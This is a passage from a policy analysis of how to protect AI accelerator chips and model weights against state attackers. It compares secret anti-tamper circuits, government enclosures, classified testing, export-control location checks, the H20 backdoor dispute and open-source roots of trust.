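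The agency would also have to trust the company. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced a new national security team, with prior government experience, that will deal with the intelligence community. An agency could contact this team first, although the announcement is mainly about export controls, with no mention of classified chip design.

Earlier that month, Nvidia's board had opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted the company's chief executive (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those reports are not evidence that he disclosed anything, but an agency deciding whether to share anti-tamper methods would probably want to see the result first. Nvidia also announced a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. The original plan was for the officer to report to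 a board committee (Bonifacic, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, 2026).

The NSA's sealed modules of the 1980s are the nearest precedent, but the government controlled who could have the equipment. No public proposal seems to recommend putting a classified circuit inside a mass-market GPU. Nevo wants faster clearances for important staff in the AI industry, but the purpose is to let agencies share classified threat information with them.

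### A version for the government

If the government bought a separate version of the chip, it could control who received that version. An adversary who bought the commercial chip would learn little about the government's version.

A new compute die would need its own layout, masks and tests. It would probably appear a year or more after the commercial one, so agencies would pay more for older performance. If TSMC made it in Taiwan, the design of the additions would still leave the United States. Intel could make it under the Secure Enclave programme, but only after Nvidia had redone the physical design.

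Changing only the package would be cheaper. A plant in the US could mount Nvidia's ordinary die beside a small security chip and cover both with a sensing mesh. A trusted American foundry could make the security chip, and Nvidia's engineers would only need to know how to connect to it. The ordinary die would have to respond to certain signals from the security chip, such as a command to erase its memory. Nvidia would have to add that connection before tape-out, so every commercial customer would receive it too.

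Even then, the compute die and HBM would come from the usual factories, and any Trojans already in those parts would remain. The mesh would also have the heat problem described earlier.

The government does not appear to be asking for either kind of special version. In ExecutiveBiz's account of the AWS deal, the security comes from the infrastructure around the GPUs.

### An ordinary GPU in a secret enclosure

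A larger enclosure would keep the secret out of Nvidia's product. A defence contractor with cleared staff could build the sensors, mesh and alarm around a finished server or rack, using Nvidia's figures for size, power and cooling. An adversary who bought a GPU would learn nothing about the enclosure and would have to obtain an enclosure as well. The government could keep a register of the enclosures and investigate any that went missing.

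A laboratory might also keep a rack-sized enclosure for several generations and replace the GPUs inside, provided the cooling could handle the newer chips. Opening the enclosure for repairs would expose its secrets to the technician, so the laboratory would need cleared repair staff or would have to send the whole unit back.

Gekker and colleagues write that FIPS 140-3 was "not designed with nation-state adversaries explicitly in scope". They want stricter specifications that include active intrusion detection and defences against electromagnetic and power analysis. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. For a complete module that holds and runs a model, they suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss, and they expect the accelerator's design to limit speed more than the security does. A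 full module is probably several years from production, so nobody has measured the actual loss.

An attacker might bypass the enclosure's walls and look for weaknesses where its parts connect. O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone could exploit these connections to take a system apart and reassemble it without breaching the chip. They suggest component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination, and tamper defences that check and trigger one another.

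A commercial GPU could be paired with a secret enclosure. The GPU would not load weights until the enclosure's controller had authenticated itself, and it would erase its memory if the controller signaled an intrusion or stopped responding. Nvidia could build this feature into every chip without knowing how the enclosure detects intrusions. Someone would have to manage the keys. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor does this in today's TEEs, but that a secure weight module may need a different arrangement.

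### A test with a one-word answer

In a secret test, Nvidia would hand over samples and design files, and cleared testers would attack them and report whether they had succeeded. The test would add nothing to the chip itself. Gekker and colleagues think government teams that draw on intelligence can provide better assessments than commercial testers. Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using methods that include physical intrusion and unpublished software flaws. Both proposals concern whole companies or systems, but the same agencies could test a chip.

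If the agency reported only that the chip had failed, it would protect its attack method but give the designers almost no help finding the flaw, which could be anywhere in billions of transistors. The agency could instead name the weak circuit, or explain the attack to a cleared engineer who would then tell colleagues what to change. Explaining more would make the repair easier but would also make the secret more likely to get out. A foreign laboratory that bought versions of the chip from before and after the repair could also compare them to see what had changed.

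Even a series of one-word answers can reveal the agency's attack method. Suppose the attack works on only one of 1,024 circuits. A spy at the vendor could submit test chips with different halves of the circuits protected, and each verdict would halve the number of possible circuits. Ten verdicts would identify the right one. The agency could prevent this by limiting how many designs each vendor may submit.

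Timing is a more common problem. If the agency tests finished chips, it reaches its verdict after tape-out. If testing took six months and redesign and manufacture took another nine, the corrected chip would come out after its successor had gone on sale. A vendor could first have the root of trust and encryption engine tested on a small test chip, then reuse those circuits in several generations.

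Government reviewers could also work at the vendor while it designs the chip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor, and Gekker and colleagues mention this as a model for continuous assessment of AI companies. Reviewers at the vendor could object to a mistake before tape-out, when it would still be cheap to correct.

### How the routes compare

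| Route | What stays secret | Who needs clearance | What an adversary learns by buying a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published requirements | The attacks behind them | Agency staff, perhaps a few reviewers at vendors | How the vendor met a public rule |
| Secret circuit | Its design, until someone photographs it | A design team at the vendor | The whole circuit, after enough laboratory work |
| Government version | The additions to the chip or package | Designers and packaging staff | Little, if the commercial chip lacks the additions |
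| Government enclosure | Sensors, layout and alarm settings | The contractor and repair staff | How the GPU connects to the enclosure |
| Secret test | Methods and detailed findings | Testers, perhaps a few engineers at the vendor | Changes between versions, which may hint at a flaw |

| Route | Effect on area and performance | Time | Who has proposed or tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published requirements | From almost none to perhaps 10% to 20% slower | One to four years for new designs | Thiergart and colleagues, IAPS |
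| Secret circuit | About 0.1% of the chip for 100 million transistors | One to four years, plus clearances | NSA in the 1980s, for cipher equipment |
| Government version | Probably a generation behind if the die is new | A year or more after the commercial chip | NSA, for secure telephones |
| Government enclosure | Small connection on the chip; target of under 10% slower for a full module | 18 months to four years for the tamper protection | Transfer of the technology: Nevo. Stricter specifications: Gekker and colleagues |
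| Secret test | None | Months, but repairs may wait for the next design | Nevo, Gekker and colleagues |

The secret circuit looks like the worst choice for a GPU sold on the open market. It would require a cleared team, complicate exports and foreign manufacture, and stay secret only until a foreign laboratory reverse-engineered the chip. A government version would become more attractive if Congress approved the larger budget, but only the version with a new package seems likely to keep up with Nvidia's schedule.

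The other three routes could work together. Vendors could put memory encryption and the connection for an enclosure in every chip, under published requirements. Laboratories with the most valuable models could buy the enclosure, and agencies could test both the chips and the enclosure. Most of Nvidia's customers would then pay only for the memory encryption, which Nvidia could let them turn off. The enclosure is the weak part of this plan, because nobody has publicly shown one that can cool a current accelerator and withstand an attack by a state.

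### What the US government has done so far

Nevo's 2025 proposal, *Sprint*, is the most direct call to transfer this kind of knowledge. Nevo wants the government to fund work that would make anti-tamper and emission-control techniques cheaper and quicker to include in ordinary hardware design. Agencies would license or release their technology, and either CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, or the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run facilities to test attacks on AI hardware. The aim is to have the tools for SL5 ready within two or three years, even if nobody uses all of them immediately.

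Nevo also wants DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation to fund new protections until they reach at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. A component at that level has worked in realistic conditions but is still well short of a product.

One suggested funding source is a grant programme for small businesses, which would suit a start-up building enclosures better than it would suit Nvidia. The larger obstacle is that the government has refused to share some anti-tamper technology in the past. Nevo acknowledges that sharing it is sensitive but does not explain how to overcome this. An agency might be more willing to license a technique to a cleared contractor that builds enclosures than to a company that would sell it worldwide.

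Official policy has concentrated on data centres. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In July 2026, NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, that could lead to some of these standards. NIST accepted comments on it until 25 September. SP 800-239 lists threats and basic recommendations, and leaves detailed guidelines for later.

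The guidelines give only general advice on chips. They recommend a hardware root of trust and confidential computing but do not specify how strong either should be. They describe confidential computing as keeping data encrypted while a machine processes it, which is not true of the weights in an H100's memory. They list state tampering with accelerators as a threat, but leave the security of the supply chain, staff and buildings to a separate project. The guidelines are voluntary for private companies and apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems agree.

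NIST held its workshop a few days before the comment period opened. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave opening remarks, and speakers presented the SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 standard. NIST's agenda lists no speaker from the NSA, Nvidia, AMD or Intel. Turning classified knowledge about chips into public requirements would need the NSA and at least one of those chipmakers.

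A stronger route is Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to put the framework into its contracts. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the framework will cover deliberate tampering with hardware, and its strictest requirements will match the protections for national security systems. These requirements will apply to contractors that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. An AI laboratory or cloud company that wants such a contract might have to ask Nvidia for more secure chips. Crowell & Moring expect the rules to influence the wider market too.

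The next defence act may add little. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 in July 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes one AI measure in it, a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. The Senate had not begun debating the bill in July, and in November Legal 500 still considered its future uncertain. IAPS wants NIST to develop a data-centre standard with the NSA's AI Security Center and the Pentagon, starting with current good practice and later adding levels of protection against state attackers. It is not clear that Congress will give the NSA this role.

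Lawmakers have recently paid more attention to where Nvidia's chips go, and Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Nvidia has responded by requiring some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for government audits. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The tool can help find a smuggled GPU, but it doesn't make the chip harder to open.

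Nvidia does not seem to have announced any agreement with the NSA to design or test a GPU. The closest public arrangements, Intel's Secure Enclave award and the AWS deal, cover other parts of the problem. An unannounced agreement could exist, since Intel did not disclose its setting for the NSA's High Assurance Platform until researchers found it.

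## Would buyers trust a chip whose security they cannot inspect?

The features that protect a hardened accelerator from thieves also stop the customer from inspecting or modifying it. A sensor that erases the keys when a thief opens the package will also erase them when the customer's inspector does. A chip that runs only the manufacturer's firmware won't run a version that the customer has checked and prefers. If part of the circuit is classified, the customer can't read a description of it.

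A buyer who can't inspect a chip's security can't rule out a back door, a hidden way for someone else to read data or control the chip. A related worry is a kill switch, which would let someone else turn the chip off. In 2025 these fears led to a public dispute over an Nvidia chip, although nobody has shown that it contained either.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it there. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

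Congress was also looking for ways to stop smugglers from taking more powerful chips to China. In May, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for tracking the location of exported GPUs. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the White House supported exploring the idea in its July AI Action Plan. Some commentators and policymakers also wanted kill switches.

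In mid-July Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain whether the chip had back doors. The regulator cited the American calls for location tracking, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 could do either.

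Nvidia replied within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily reported. It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. The denial may well have been true, but a customer couldn't confirm it. Gu and colleagues had to ask Nvidia to explain the undocumented registers they found on an H100, and a Chinese customer would also have had to ask Nvidia and trust the answer.

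Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and none to customers in China in the next quarter. The US began issuing export licences in August, but sales in the quarter that ended in October were only about $50 million. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, especially for government work.

It is hard to tell how much of this loss came from distrust. The American licence rule caused the first drop. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security complaint is a convenient way to encourage that. But the American proposals made the complaint much more plausible, and Nvidia could not offer evidence that an outsider could check.

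Sales have not recovered. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Its revenue from Chinese data centres is near zero, according to an August company statement cited in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

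### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill's hardware requirements have become less strict since the dispute. An August 2025 text (U.S. House, 2025) would have required every exported AI chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a longer text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

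The U.S. House's June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. This could be hardware, firmware or software, but regular audits at the customer's site could also qualify, so an exporter might comply without changing the chip. The requirement would start within a year of the act becoming law, and chips inside the United States would be exempt.

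The amendment states that it does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

A foreign buyer might not find this very reassuring. A law that doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch gives buyers less assurance than one that forbids the Secretary to require it. The Secretary would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use of a chip, and could later require some of them in exports. The reports to Congress could have classified annexes, so a buyer might never learn why the government had chosen a particular mechanism. But the Secretary would have to consider whether each mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities, and give priority to reducing risks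 to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

Current GPUs can support one kind of location check. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its identity key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply have covered at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled there could not reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 25 milliseconds.

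A smuggler who extracted the chip's identity key could leave a small device in Malaysia to sign replies to the location check, so the check is only as strong as the protection around the key. The US government therefore has reason to want tamper-resistant keys in exported chips, where the owner may be the attacker. American laboratories want the same protection for a different reason.

Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that infers a GPU's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect exported equipment in person. These checks differ from a back door because customers know about them.

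The act's chances have improved, but Congress has not passed it. The Senate's version of the defence bill includes it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the administration had not endorsed it as of November. The technology industry has opposed it and two related bills on chip exports, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Lawmakers circulated revised wording in November, so the final requirements may differ from the June text.

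The measures were still pending on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass at up to 65%.

### Designs that anyone can read

Some engineers think a chip's security design should be public, so that buyers don't have to take the manufacturer's word for what it does. Google and several partners started OpenTitan in 2019 to produce an open-source root of trust, which can be a separate security chip or part of a larger one. Anyone can read its firmware and circuit description, including the design of an AES engine that uses masking to resist side-channel attacks. As Kerckhoffs's principle suggests, this kind of defence doesn't need a secret design.

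Caliptra is more directly relevant to accelerators because AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 as a shared root of trust for data-centre chips such as CPUs and GPUs. Competing companies could share it because customers don't choose a GPU for its root of trust. The companies would be far less willing to publish the designs of their arithmetic units.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls for flexHEG, the proposed hardware for proving how an owner uses an accelerator, to be fully open source and auditable by outsiders, but also to resist tampering by states. It needs both properties because it is meant to support treaties. A state has to believe that a rival can't cheat, and also that the rival hasn't hidden a way to spy on it or shut down its chips.

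Under the proposal by Petrie and colleagues, the accelerator never sends information without the owner's permission and can work with no outside connection. The owner can compile each firmware update from the published code. The hardware accepts an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it. With five parties and a threshold of three, no single government could impose new rules, but any three acting together could. A threshold of four would make that harder, but any two parties could block an urgent security fix. To limit the risk of harsh new rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return at any time to a minimal set that everyone accepted at the start.

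Ansari notes that the flexHEG designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the processor that checks the rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that outsiders would struggle to audit security hardware spread throughout an accelerator. They suggest putting it in dedicated blocks whose designs the manufacturer could publish while keeping the rest of the chip secret.

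An open design could also make it easier for agencies to use classified knowledge. If an agency knew of an unpublished attack on Caliptra, it could propose a change to stop it. Outsiders might not understand why the change helped, but they could check that it created no obvious way to reach the keys. They would still have to watch for unexplained constants like those in Dual_EC_DRBG, whose design was also public.

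### From the published design to the chip

| Part of the chip | What a project can publish | How a buyer can check their own chip |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Source code | Compile it and compare its fingerprint with the chip's attestation |
| Circuit description | Source code | No direct check; the attestation doesn't measure the circuit |
| Layout | Often little, because foundries keep their cell libraries confidential | Compare images of sample chips with the layout file, if the manufacturer provides it |
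| Rest of the accelerator | Usually nothing | Mostly by testing how it behaves from outside |

Firmware is the easiest part to check, but a foundry that altered the root of trust could make the chip report the published firmware's fingerprint while running different firmware.

Reading the circuit description can't reveal such a change, and comparing finished chips with the layout is slow and destroys the chips examined. Petrie and colleagues accept that the supply chain would need monitoring that satisfies every party, and suggest random inspections. States that distrust one another would have to agree on who may enter a factory in Taiwan or Arizona and what they may see there.

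The unpublished part of the accelerator is also a problem, because Caliptra could work exactly as its code describes while a circuit elsewhere on the chip copied weights from memory.

Publishing everything would also show attackers where the tamper sensors are. If each unit had a different sensor layout, a flexHEG manufacturer could keep the layouts secret but publish how the sensors work and how well they performed in tests. A buyer could open a few units to check that the sensors were present without learning the layouts of other buyers' units.

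### When the government is a partner

People who want more government involvement can reply that an American AI laboratory is in a different position from a Chinese buyer. It mainly fears theft by a foreign state, and its own government wants to prevent that theft too. A laboratory that refused an agency's threat information, protective technology or testing because it couldn't inspect every detail might end up less secure.

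The government also has less need for secret access to a domestic laboratory, because it can often get information openly through contracts, laws or court orders. If it uses the same chips for its own classified work, it has a strong reason to want them secure. A laboratory may be able to learn more than whether a chip passed, since a few employees with clearances could read the detailed findings, much as government customers can read the classified risk assessments for CSfC.

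Within one country, a trusted third party can sometimes replace inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that cloud providers could check accelerator use for a domestic regulator, but that rival states may not have a third party they both trust. Classified assurance has the same limit, because an American defence contractor can reasonably rely on an NSA verdict but a Chinese ministry would be foolish to do so.

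This is a good argument for accepting secret tests, but a weaker one for accepting secret circuits. A back door built for a friendly agency is still a weakness that someone else may find. An intruder did something similar with Juniper's firewalls by replacing one number. A laboratory might also fall out with its own government, or have foreign customers who don't trust that government. Even a domestic buyer should want to know that the chip has no hidden access path.

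### One chip for two markets

Nvidia could sell the same hardened chip to everyone, with public requirements and an open root of trust, so no buyer would have to wonder what another country's version contained. But the protection would have to be cheap. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with strong high-level support. On a $30,000 accelerator, those increases would be $300 to $600, $1,500, and $6,000. Memory encryption that made the chip 10% to 20% slower would therefore probably have to be optional.

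US intelligence agencies that want to read foreign data might also object. If one of them persuaded Nvidia to leave a weakness in the common chip, American laboratories' chips would have it too.

Separate American and export versions would avoid this, and Nvidia has shown with the H20 that it can make a chip for one market. But foreign buyers would then ask what the American version had that theirs lacked. If both versions used the same die, with the classified circuit disabled in exports, foreign laboratories could still examine that circuit. The June text of the Chip Security Act would create another kind of difference, because it exempts chips in the United States and lets the Secretary vary the mechanisms by region and customer.

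The most practical arrangement is probably still to sell everyone an ordinary GPU and offer a classified enclosure to American customers who need one. But a suspicious regulator could fairly call the GPU's connection to the enclosure a kill switch, because a signal sent over it would make the chip erase its memory and stop working.

Nvidia could reduce the suspicion by publishing exactly how the connection works and making it a physical wire that no network message can operate. It could also leave the connection off by default and let a customer disable it permanently by blowing a fuse. The customer could test this by sending the erase signal to a few chips and confirming that nothing happened. This test wouldn't rule out a second, undocumented switch. A buyer could keep the accelerators on an isolated network to block remote commands, but that wouldn't stop a switch set to act on a particular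 date.

Many foreign buyers would probably accept these limits, since the leading alternatives to Nvidia's accelerators also come from American companies. China is the main exception, because it has its own chipmakers and a government willing to favour them. Publishing a hardened GPU's design would therefore probably do more to keep customers in Europe or the Gulf than to win back Chinese ones.
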